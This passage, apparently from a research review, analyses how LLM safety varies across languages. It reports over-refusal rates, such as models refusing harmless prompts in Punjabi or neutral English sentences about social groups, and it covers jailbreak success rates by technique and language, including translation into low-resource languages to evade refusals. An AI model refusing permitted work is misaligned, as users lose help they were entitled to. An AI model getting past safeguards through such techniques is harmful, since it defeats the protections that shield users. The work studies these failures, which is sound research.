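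Their second argument is that the effect of language varied by attack. They report that role-play and four other techniques became less effective in Spanish, while attacks using a harmful image became more effective. These odds ratios also seem to be relative to a reference category. Role-play attacks had 3.2 times the odds of success of attacks that add distracting noise in English and 1.5 times in Spanish, and dividing the Spanish figure by the English one gives roughly the published 0.45. The figure for harmful images, 1.58, is probably relative to attacks that put text inside an image. Success for image prompts as a whole fell from 26.7% in English to about 22% in Spanish. There is therefore reasonable evidence that techniques responded differently to translation, but only weak evidence that image attacks became more effective.

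The direction of the overall gap also doesn't fit the standard explanation. If safety training happens mostly in English, models should resist role-play better in English, but here they resisted it worse. Ford and colleagues suggest that this training makes models responsive to the rhetoric of English jailbreaks, which then has less effect in Spanish. A simpler possible explanation is that the red-teamers refined their attacks in English and translation made them less persuasive. Ford and colleagues reject this because image attacks were more effective in Spanish, but that result is the weaker part of their evidence. Lee and colleagues' Korean jailbreak results show a gap in the same direction, as do the models that failed most often in English in the Stanford study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues.

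### The part the model leaves out

The mixed-effects model has no term for the interaction between individual requests and language. It estimates a single level of difficulty for each request across both languages, along with language effects for broad types such as role-play. If one role-play request works only in English and another only in Spanish, the model treats the difference as chance. The share of the variation due to this interaction is therefore unknown, and the intervals around the language effects are probably too narrow.

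The ratings are public, so other researchers could add the missing term. But they would need new answers from the models to separate a real interaction from run-to-run variation, because each model answered each version of a request only once in each language.

### Languages with less training text

English and Spanish are both high-resource languages, so a small gap between them is weak evidence about Odia or Swahili. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in twelve South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. They wrote 500 English prompts, 125 of them harmless, on topics such as caste, religion and health misinformation, and native speakers translated them all. GPT-4o then labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

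The paper lists how much each model's rate of safe answers varied between languages. If these figures are standard deviations, as the paper's definition implies, language accounts for between 1.3% (GPT-4o Mini) and 11% (Mistral-7B) of the total variation, with an average of about 6%. That is well above the English–Spanish figure but still small. The two figures also measure different outcomes, since a "safe" answer here could be a helpful reply to a harmless prompt.

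The paper's headline result sounds far more alarming, with only 12.8% of prompts receiving the same label in every language, but twelve labels seldom all match. If each had an independent 85% chance of being the usual label for that prompt, all twelve would match just 14% of the time. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, lower the figure further. If a model behaved identically in all twelve languages but the judge mislabelled one answer in ten at random, only 28% of prompts would have matching labels. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was moderate, at a kappa of 0.64. The paper also gives each model a consistency score between 58% and 85%, which must measure something looser than complete agreement.

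Some models refused many harmless prompts. The highest rate was 61.6%, for Mistral-7B in Punjabi, although the overall rate reported in the paper was only 4% to 9%. Mistral-7B is a small, old model and may have refused because it couldn't understand the Punjabi. Qwen 1.5, another old model, gave ambiguous answers to 54% of prompts in Odia, which also looks more like a language problem than a safety decision. Translation could explain a little of the variation, since reviewers replaced 28 of the 720 translations they checked, and most of the others weren't checked.

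False refusals can also be more common in English. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 neutral sentence openings about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and in machine-translated Swahili. Swahili makes up about 0.01% of Common Crawl. GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

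All 169 refusals in this test were in English, but the language share is only 1.8% because GPT-5.2 still completed 97% of the English sentences. The refusals were concentrated on a few groups, with 104 on prompts about race or ethnicity. The paper gives a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but this seems to be that group's share of all refusals (30 of 169). If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English sentences about Black people, or 60%, and none of the same sentences in Swahili. Some translations were faulty, including the word for "Sikh", but this is unlikely to explain all 169 cases. The result suggests certain English words set off the refusals.

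In the same study, GPT-5.2 completed sentences with a stereotype at almost the same overall rate in English (43.4%) and Swahili (44.8%). For race and ethnicity, however, the rate was 12 percentage points higher in Swahili. An AI judge classified the completions, and its accuracy on a separate task, recognising stress in social media posts, was 8 points lower in Swahili than in English. Some of the 12-point difference could therefore come from the judge.

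The same calculation gives much larger shares when applied to the rates from other tests already described. The table includes two of these tests: *LSR*, which used four West African languages, and the 2023 test of GPT-4 by Yong, Menghini and Bach. Each share compares English with one other language, weighted equally.

| Languages compared | Outcome | Rate in English | Rate in other language | Language share |
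|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish, four models | Successful attacks | 27.8% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| English and Swahili, GPT-5.2 | Refusals of neutral prompts | 3.4% | 0% | 1.8% |
| English and a West African language | Refusals of harmful requests | About 90% | 35% to 55% | 15% to 32% |
| English and Zulu, GPT-4 in 2023 | Successful attacks | Just under 1% | 53% | 34% |

Language accounts for a larger share of the variation in languages that the models handle less well, though the outcomes and models also differ. The share can depend as much on the outcome measured as on the language. In the Somali test, language accounted for far more of the variation in refusals than in compliance.

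### What developers report for newer models

Most of the models in these studies are a year or more old. For newer ones, the main public evidence is the *system card*, the test report a developer publishes with a model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described tests of harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It gives only one rate for all seven languages combined, but that rate still limits how large the gap between languages can be.

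Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests when developers accessed it directly, without a system prompt, so it can't have refused a noticeable share in any of the seven languages. In Anthropic's chat application, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, 0.47% of its answers to harmful requests assisted with the harm. If each language had the same number of requests, the rate in the worst one could be at most seven times as high, or 3.3%. Without the system prompt, the overall rate was 5.3%. By the same reasoning, the rate in one language could have been as high as 37%, so we can learn little from the pooled figure about gaps between languages in that setting.

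A few months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covered the same seven languages. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of its appendix, the model gave harmless responses to 97.8% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between languages, and refused almost no harmless requests in any of them. Results varied much more by topic. Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of the harmful requests about illegal and controlled substances, and these failures accounted for nearly all of the gap by which it trailed an earlier Claude model.

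OpenAI tested GPT-5 in multiple languages. The sections on unsafe requests and jailbreaks in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give results by type of harm but not by language. Anthropic's pooled figures are therefore more useful for judging gaps between languages, but the seven languages they cover include none of those with the largest gaps in outside tests, such as Zulu and Somali.

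## Why do some requests fail only in some languages?

Ford and colleagues treated each request as equally difficult in English and Spanish, so they could not tell whether a gap between the languages is spread over all requests or concentrated in a few. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model that can distinguish these cases. In their data, knowing only the language hardly helps predict whether an answer will be safe, but knowing both the language and the request helps a great deal.

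### Item response theory

A student's exam score depends on the student's ability and on how hard the questions are. Item response theory (IRT) estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give the simplest version, in which the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and σ is the function that converts log-odds into a probability. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 1 above the difficulty has a 73% chance.

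Many versions add a *discrimination* parameter a, giving σ(a(θ − b)). This parameter is high for questions that sharply separate stronger students from weaker ones. Suppose one student's ability is 0.5 below a question's difficulty and another's is 0.5 above it. Their chances of answering correctly are 38% and 62% if the discrimination is 1, and 18% and 82% if it is 3.

Test designers also look for *differential item functioning*, where a question is harder for one group of students than for an equally able group. For example, a maths problem about baseball may be harder for students who have never seen the game.

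The students can also be language models, and the groups can be languages. Dhar and colleagues gave about 100 fairly small open models the same maths problems in eleven languages and the same knowledge questions in seven. On average across the other languages, 48% of the maths problems and 32% of the knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder than in English, even after allowing for some languages being harder overall. For knowledge questions in Swahili, the figure was 69%. Interactions between question and language are therefore common even where safety plays no part.

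### The six terms

Zhang and colleagues treat each language model as a student and a safe answer as a correct one. A "hard" request is therefore one that models often answer harmfully. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Term | Differs between | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Models | How safe the model is |
| δ | Models and languages | How much safer this model is in this language |
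| β | Requests | How hard the request is |
| γ | Languages | How much harder requests in general are in this language |
| τ | Requests and languages | How much harder this request is in this language than the other terms predict |
| α | Requests | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

The last language term, τ, is the interaction between group and request. Zhang and colleagues set δ, γ and τ to zero in English, so these terms measure differences from English. This makes θ in effect the model's safety in English, although they describe it as language-agnostic.

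In an invented example of how the terms combine, a model with θ = 2 receives the same two requests in English and Swahili. Both requests have β = −1 and α = 1. In Swahili, the model is slightly less safe than its English record suggests (δ = −0.2), and requests are slightly harder (γ = 0.3). One of the two requests also has τ = 2 in Swahili.

| | Either request in English | Ordinary request in Swahili | High-τ request in Swahili |
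|---|---|---|---|
| Model's safety, θ + δ | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Request's difficulty, β + γ + τ | −1.0 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| Difference | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a safe answer | 95% | 92% | 62% |

The Swahili average is 77%, which would look like a general weakness in the language although one request causes most of it.

The effect of τ on the answers depends on the request's α. A τ of 1 shifts the log-odds by α, which ranged from 0.27 to 8.11 in the real data. The rate of safe answers also depends on how hard the request was to begin with. In Bengali, a question about selling drugs to children had a τ of 5.2 and one about a nuclear attack had a τ of 1.3, yet models answered each safely about 69% of the time. A list of requests with high τ therefore shows where results differ most from what English would predict, and may leave out the most dangerous requests.

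Giving each model a single θ assumes that a model safe on one topic tends to be safe on others. Zhang and colleagues checked this with factor analysis, which looks for separate patterns behind the results. On MultiJail, the main pattern was 7.4 times as strong as the next, well above their threshold of 3. On XSafety, another multilingual test set, the ratio was only 3.3.

A more doubtful assumption is that discrimination (α) is the same in every language. Dhar and colleagues measured how similarly questions rank across languages, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For the maths problems, agreement was 0.54 on difficulty but only about 0.18 on discrimination. If the same is true of safety requests, some of what Zhang and colleagues measure as τ is a change in α.

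### Keeping γ and τ apart

If every request were 0.5 harder in Swahili, the IRT model could express this as a γ of 0.5 with every τ at zero, or as a γ of zero with every τ at 0.5. Both versions predict the same answers, so we can't tell from the data alone which is right.

The usual solution is to find *anchors*, questions that are equally hard for every group once the general difference between groups is set aside. Zhang and colleagues dropped requests that models answered safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. They then compared how each remaining request behaved in English and in the other languages, and kept the 40 with the smallest differences. For these anchors, they used a prior (an assumption about which values are likely) that holds τ very close to zero. If the anchors fail more often in Swahili, the increase is therefore attributed to γ. If another request fails even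 more often than the anchors suggest, its τ rises.

The τ values for the other requests have a *horseshoe prior*, which assumes that most are near zero but allows a few to be very large. This makes the IRT model less likely to spread a general language effect over hundreds of small τ values. The correlation between a language's γ and its average τ was 0.08 with the horseshoe prior, compared with 0.19 with an ordinary bell-shaped prior.

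Choosing anchors is somewhat circular, because finding requests that are equally hard in every language requires the scale the anchors are supposed to provide. Zhang and colleagues call their method a heuristic and tested it on simulated data. When half of the requests had gaps resembling the real estimates, 27% of the chosen anchors (about 11 of 40) also had gaps. When all the gaps made requests harder, 60% of the anchors had gaps, which is worse than choosing at random. Dhar and colleagues' results suggest that gaps in half of the requests would not be unusual.

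Anchors also don't separate γ from δ, because raising both γ and every model's δ by 0.2 leaves all predictions unchanged. The average δ outside English was −0.26, so δ probably includes part of the general effect of language, which makes γ hard to interpret on its own.

### How well each term predicts safety

Zhang and colleagues sent the 315 MultiJail requests, each in ten languages, to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly smaller ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, giving 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to every prompt from each configuration, or 1.9 million answers in total.

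They then hid a random fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe answer above a randomly chosen unsafe one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction based on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Language alone | 0.531 |
| Request and language together | 0.896 |
| IRT model without τ | 0.888 |
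| IRT model with τ | 0.940 |

Language alone predicts failure barely better than chance. Knowing the model gives an AUC of about 0.70, and adding the language raises it only to 0.71.

Adding τ to the IRT model raises its score from 0.888 to 0.940, which closes almost half of the remaining gap to a perfect score. This gain is a better guide to the size of the interaction than the figure of 0.896. That figure does not show that the interaction is large, because a request's average in one language also reflects how hard the request is in every language. The gain is not a share of the variance, so it can't be compared with the percentages calculated earlier for other studies. But it shows that certain combinations of request and language are regularly less safe than one would expect from the request and the language separately.

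Hiding results at random makes prediction fairly easy, because the same model at another setting has usually answered the same prompt. Hiding every result from one developer is a harder test, and in it τ raised the AUC from 0.807 to 0.834, about half the earlier gain. τ improved prediction for all five developers, so their models share some weaknesses. Using the average for each request and language worked better still, with an AUC of 0.863.

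When a whole language was hidden, the IRT model had no τ for it and could use only what it had learned about the requests and models from the other languages. Its average AUC was still 0.875, so a request that is hard in nine languages is usually hard in the tenth. This is the study's best evidence that what users ask matters more than the language they use.

### When English is the least safe language

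English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. If language made no difference, any given language would come last about one time in ten, or in about six configurations. Because settings of the same model behave alike, counting models is more informative than counting configurations. At the standard setting, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models.

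The Grok versions that don't reason before answering showed a large gap, with unsafe answers 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The calculation used earlier gives a language share of about 3.5%, the same as for Pixtral, which also did worse in English than in Spanish. For the Grok versions that do reason first, the rates were 10.0% in English and 6.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was only about 3% across all languages, so its reversal probably involves few answers.

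In the Somali test, apparent differences in safety often came from models that couldn't follow the prompt. This doesn't explain Grok's results, because its unsafe rates changed by less than one percentage point when Zhang and colleagues removed answers showing that it had misunderstood.

The reversal also appeared on XSafety, again in 22 configurations, but this time out of 53. Eight Grok configurations that had done worst in English no longer did, while eight GPT configurations now did. So it is fairly well established that some models do worst in English, but which models do so depends on the test.

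A separate test of newer models gives the pattern limited support. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scored models from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal) on harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Seven of the twelve models that received the prompts scored lower on the four languages combined than on English alone, with the largest drop, 0.12, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both, and two DeepSeek models scored 0.03 higher on the combined set. Moderation filters blocked every prompt to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so their perfect scores don't measure how the models themselves handle different languages.

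Nobody has shown why the reversal happens. The prompts may have become less persuasive in translation, as already suggested for the English–Spanish results, since both MultiJail and XSafety were written in English. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, because all the models received the same prompts and only some developers' models reversed. Their argument is incomplete, because more persuasive English prompts could raise the unsafe rate in English for every model but make English the least safe language only for models whose safety is otherwise similar across languages. Testing models on requests written separately in each language and matched for harm would help settle this, but Zhang and colleagues know of no data set that fully meets those requirements.

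### Which requests have the largest gaps

Large gaps are most common in Javanese and Swahili, the two languages with the least training text. In Javanese, 44% of non-anchor requests were harder than in English, and in Swahili 34% were. In the other seven languages, including Bengali, the share was between 17% and 27%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the gaps tend to be largest for physical crimes, such as theft and weapons offences, and smaller for abstract harms such as discrimination. Among the 100 combinations of request and language with the highest τ, the average was 4.0 for theft and 2.2 for discrimination.

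Much of the result for theft comes from a single request, about hot-wiring a car. It accounts for seven of the 15 highest values of τ, each in a different language, ranging from 5.0 in Italian to 8.6 in Swahili. Without those seven, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. The evidence about physical crimes is therefore limited. On XSafety, the highest average τ was for prompts that give the model unsafe instructions or try to divert it from its task, neither of which is a physical crime.

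Type of harm and language together explain only 8% of the variation in τ, so a developer who knows that a request is about theft and in Swahili still knows very little about whether it has an unusual gap. The only reliable way to find out is to test that request.

The hot-wiring request also shows a limit of the method. Models handle it much more safely in English than in most other languages, and because τ is always zero in English, the difference appears as a high τ in those languages. If Swahili were the reference language, English would have a strongly negative τ for this request, and the values for Bengali and Thai would be close to zero.

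This seems to be common. The strongest pattern Zhang and colleagues found in the τ values was a gap of similar size between English and each of the nine other languages. A weaker pattern separated Chinese, Arabic and Italian from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Much of τ therefore reflects a difference between English and all the other languages, and the size of that difference varies from request to request.

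The list of problem requests changes with the reference language for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference. The lists of the 100 highest values had an average overlap of 0.38, so two lists typically shared about 55 entries, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The number of configurations that did worst in English stayed between 19 and 22.

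### Bad translations and cultural gaps

Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translation seems to be a small part of why a request can be less safe in one language than in another. They scored every translation with four automatic quality measures. Better translations had slightly lower τ, with an average correlation of about −0.10.

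That may be an underestimate, because the automatic measures are poor. Their scores correlated with native speakers' ratings at only 0.09 in Chinese, 0.24 in Thai and 0.29 in Bengali. An unreliable measure of quality will correlate weakly with anything. But the native speakers' ratings of all 315 requests in those three languages had an even weaker relationship with τ, at −0.01. No native speakers rated the translations into Javanese and Swahili, where large gaps are most common.

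Translation quality still matters in the extreme cases. Native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, although professional-quality human translation was supposed to be one of MultiJail's strengths. Six of these had τ values among the 50 most extreme, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, the hot-wiring request had become a question about warming a car. A request about drugging someone's drink had become one about drinking it, in both Bengali and Chinese.

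These findings are compatible. Severe mistranslations are rare, so they have little effect on a correlation over all requests, but they can have a large effect on the requests where they occur. The average τ was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones.

Such cases are hard to interpret as evidence about safety. The judge marked more than half of the answers to the Bengali hot-wiring request as unsafe. The models may have inferred the original meaning, since the prompt still mentioned the alarm. Alternatively, the judge may have marked advice about warming a car as harmful, in which case there was no safety failure.

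Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, conclude instead that translation quality is the critical factor in whether jailbreaks succeed in low-resource languages. However, their human translators also adapted to the models' replies, which may explain some of the difference.

A good translation may also lose what makes a request alarming. Native speakers examined 30 requests with perfect translation scores and extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12. One Bengali example asked for a named person's Social Security number, an American identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries. In five of the 12, the meaning was intact, but the request seemed less threatening, less specific, or different in formality from the English.

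This is weak evidence that cultural gaps cause high τ, because the native speakers did not examine a comparison group of requests with ordinary τ. MultiJail contains many references to American people and institutions, so cultural gaps might be just as common in those requests. Zhang and colleagues also treat culture as a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected literal translations of harmful prompts, then rewrote them to suit local culture while keeping the intent. The researchers measured how strongly each version produced the internal signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in English. Across three small open models and the four languages, the literal translations kept at most 27% of the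 English signal and usually less than 10%. The cultural rewrites raised or lowered this share by at most about three percentage points. If cultural wording were the main problem, rewriting should have made a larger and more consistent difference. These figures measure activity inside the models, not whether the models refused the prompts.

Two other explanations also seem unlikely. Some MultiJail requests look harmless, such as one asking how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, but τ was unrelated to how harmless a request looked. It also did not depend on how much translation lengthened or shortened the prompt, measured in the word fragments that models process. Most of the variation in τ therefore has no known cause.

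### Which part of the prompt is in the other language

Translating a whole prompt changes several things at once. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated the parts separately. They split each harmful prompt into an instruction, such as "Write a script", and the harmful content it applied to. Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of each prompt. The few words connecting the parts stayed in English.

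The study began with 300 prompts and kept the 190 that divided cleanly into an instruction and content and made sense in all nine versions. Each model answered every version once. The main comparison was between translating only the instruction and translating only the content of the same prompt. A positive figure below means that the model refused more often when only the instruction was translated.

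| Model | Difference in refusal, Spanish | Difference in refusal, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 points | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.5 points | +1.6 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 points | +2.6 points |

Only the Spanish result for Mistral is clearly larger than expected by chance after correction for the number of comparisons. Mistral refused 28 prompts when the instruction was in Spanish but not when the content was, and only two prompts showed the reverse. Zhou and colleagues added Mistral and GPT-5.4 mini after seeing the results for the other two models, so the finding needs repeating on new prompts. GPT-5.4 mini refused at least 97% of prompts in every version, which left little room for a difference between versions.

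Mistral gave harmful answers to 11.1% of prompts written entirely in English. Translating only the instruction into Spanish barely changed the rate (11.6%), but translating only the content raised it to 22.6%, and translating both gave 21.6%. For Mistral, nearly all of the difference between English and Spanish therefore came from the content. In Chinese, translating only the instruction had almost as much effect (18.9%) as translating only the content (19.5%), so a single figure for the effect of language on Mistral would hide how the two languages differ.

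One possible explanation is that the model recognises harmful content less reliably outside English. The model may also have learned to refuse some of the exact English phrases, because the English prompts came from public test sets, as in the Somali test. Another possible explanation is the length of the translated text. In the Chinese versions of the 190 prompts, the content averaged 14.3 characters and the instruction 6.1, so translating the content put more of the prompt into another language than translating the instruction did.

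Poor understanding does not seem to explain the results for Gemini, the only model Zhou and colleagues checked for this. Among prompts whose two parts Gemini could correctly identify, the differences were 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, close to the original 5.3. But the Spanish difference was no longer statistically significant in this smaller group. No model showed a clear difference in refusal on 50 harmless prompts, though a real difference could easily be missed with so few prompts.

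### The language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually in the language of the prompt or in English. Switching a prompt from English to Chinese may therefore also change the language of the reasoning. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the prompt language and the reasoning language separately. They measured moral judgements, not refusals, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety.

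Researchers gave nine models 847 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test set. They presented each dilemma in English and Chinese and told the models to reason in one language or the other, making four combinations. They recorded how often each model judged that the writer was in the wrong.

On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning shifted this rate by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the language of the dilemma shifted it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same, at 6.9 and 3.3. The effect varied widely between models. Changing the reasoning language shifted the rate by more than 20 points for Ernie, a Chinese model, while either change shifted it by less than 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

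On the Reddit dilemmas, the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning changed roughly equal numbers of individual verdicts. On the Chinese dilemmas, the language of the dilemma changed more verdicts in seven of the nine models, even though it shifted the overall rate less. Many of its changes must therefore have gone in opposite directions and cancelled out. The language of the reasoning had a more uniform effect, with reasoning in Chinese mostly making verdicts more lenient. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, it acted more like γ or δ, a shift across all the dilemmas, while the language of the dilemma acted more like τ.

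If refusals work the same way, a model could have similar average safety in two languages and still fail on different requests in each, simply because the requests are written in different languages. Making the model reason in one fixed language would then remove much of the gap in average safety but leave many of these individual differences. Nobody has yet tested this on harmful requests.

The experiment also has weaknesses. The instruction to reason in Chinese described the model as a native Chinese speaker, so the model may have adopted a persona as well as a language. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, which could itself have affected the verdicts. Compliance with the instruction to switch from Chinese to English reasoning ranged from 0% to 97% across models. Among the models that mostly complied, the language of the reasoning still had the larger effect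 on the Chinese dilemmas, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

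## How much of a measured gap comes from scoring and chance?

Scoring alone can create or erase a large gap between languages. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, the languages used in the 2023 GPT-4 study, and gave them to three small open models. The attack success rate was 96.0% by one scoring method and 2.7% by another.

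### Keyword rules and answers that make no sense

The 96.0% comes from keyword matching, which counts an answer as a successful attack if it contains no phrase from a list of common refusals. For the 2.7%, a larger AI model, Qwen3-30B, rated whether each answer refused and how specific and convincing it was. The researchers also used a classifier trained on human preferences. The table compares these results with those for the same requests in English, and its last column gives the language share, calculated as before.

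| Scoring method | Success in English | Success in low-resource languages | Language share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 12.7% | 96.0% | 70% |
| Trained classifier | 1.3% | 62.7% | 43% |
| AI judge | 8.0% | 2.7% | 1.4% |

With keyword matching, the models look almost defenceless outside English. With the AI judge, they look slightly safer outside English than in it.

Much of the disagreement between keyword matching and the AI judge concerns answers that don't engage with the request. The researchers read 50 answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. In these answers the model neither helped nor refused, but keyword matching counts them as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, while the AI judge is instructed to count any answer without specific help as a refusal.

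The number of attempts also inflates the keyword figure. Each request was tried in four translated versions and counted as a success if any of the four answers lacked a refusal phrase, while each English request was tried only once. If 55% of answers to the translated versions lacked such a phrase, and the four answers were independent, 96% of requests would count as successes.

The AI judge's figure may also be wrong, because nobody checked its labels against human ones in this test and 2.7% is only 4 successes out of 150. The result also doesn't overturn the 2023 findings, which relied on human labels with a separate category for unclear answers.

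Scoring by matching a list of refusal phrases can miss refusals even when the model fully understands the request. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* notes that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid a direct no because it would be impolite.

Failure to understand the prompt, which accounted for a large part of the Somali results, was much rarer in Grok's answers. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to check for signs of it and found them in 4.0% of answers in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili, 0.7% in Bengali and 0.6% in English. The paper's overall figure of 2.2% matches the average without English. Removing these answers barely changed Grok's rates of unsafe answers.

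Some answers never get a score. In a pilot for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked. If the blocks mostly affect the worst answers, leaving those answers out will make a language look safer than it is.

### How often judges err in each language

Zhang and colleagues had two people check 30 answers in each language against labels from the judge, GPT-5.2. Agreement was not consistently lower in low-resource languages. The average kappa was 0.73 in both Bengali and Chinese, 0.96 in English, and a perfect 1.00 in Swahili, Arabic and Korean.

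Thirty answers are too few for a reliable kappa. If the judge marks four of them as unsafe and a person agrees on only three, that one disagreement lowers kappa from 1 to 0.84. Native speakers checked the Bengali, Chinese and Thai answers, while the checks in the other non-English languages relied on Google Translate. The three languages checked by native speakers have three of the four lowest kappas, so the checks that relied on translation may have missed problems that a native speaker would have noticed.

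A larger comparison used three AI judges from different developers to label 945 answers in each language. Agreement among the judges was lowest in Javanese (0.66) and Bengali (0.68), compared with 0.78 in English and 0.80 in Korean. This is better evidence of a language effect, though the effect is modest. The judges can also agree on a wrong label.

People also agree less outside English. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), native speakers labelled 100 answers in each of nine languages. Agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.86 in English and 0.82 in Spanish, but between 0.70 and 0.76 in the other seven. German, at 0.72, was only slightly higher than Bengali. AI judges seem to have more trouble rating general quality, which is less clear-cut than safety. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings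 and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites lower agreement between AI judges and people in Bengali and Odia, and one study with an average kappa of only about 0.3 across languages.

Raw agreement can hide these problems. If 97% of answers are safe, a judge that labels everything safe will agree with people 97% of the time and find no failures. Similarly, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on translated and paraphrased material and found that, in one harm category, they matched mainly because nearly every verdict was the same.

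### How a judge's errors become a gap

Comparing languages requires two error rates for each one: the share of harmful answers that the judge catches (its hit rate) and the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags (its false-alarm rate). The rate it reports is then, on average,

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare AI systems. In its example, two systems both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the judge measures a harmful-answer rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This can happen if it flags 90% of the first system's harmful answers and 30% of its safe ones, but 76% and 16% of the second's. A judge can therefore be equally accurate on two systems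 and still make the comparison between them unfair.

The same applies to languages, and when failures are rare, false alarms matter most. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2% in both English and Swahili, and the judge catches 90% of failures in both. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 5% in Swahili, the measured failure rates will be 2.8% and 6.7%, a more than twofold difference caused entirely by scoring.

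Testers who know the error rates can reverse the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For Swahili, this gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. But the correction needs good estimates of the judge's error rates in each language. A sample of 30 safe answers may be too small, because a judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe answers has a 21% chance of making no mistakes on it.

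The choice of judge can change a model's measured unsafe rate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, DeepSeek's rate fell from 2.8% to just under 2%. Many reported gaps between languages are no larger than these changes.

The judge probably explains little of the interaction between request and language (τ) in this data, since the size of τ had a correlation of only 0.10 with disagreement among the three judges. The most extreme values of τ are more suspect, because the judges' disagreement rate was 17.7% for the 100 combinations where τ was furthest from zero, compared with 9.8% for the rest.

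### How much changes from run to run

A model can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open models 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had answers with different labels.

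That figure overstates the noise, because one odd answer out of 20 is enough for a prompt to count. On average, about 95% of a prompt's answers shared the same label. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, only 11% of prompts changed label. For Llama 3.1-8B, a single run matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. Instability also varied by topic. With the same model, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were.

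Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation, but between 5% and 12% of prompts still changed label across seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1. Some of the remaining variation came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five word-for-word identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts.

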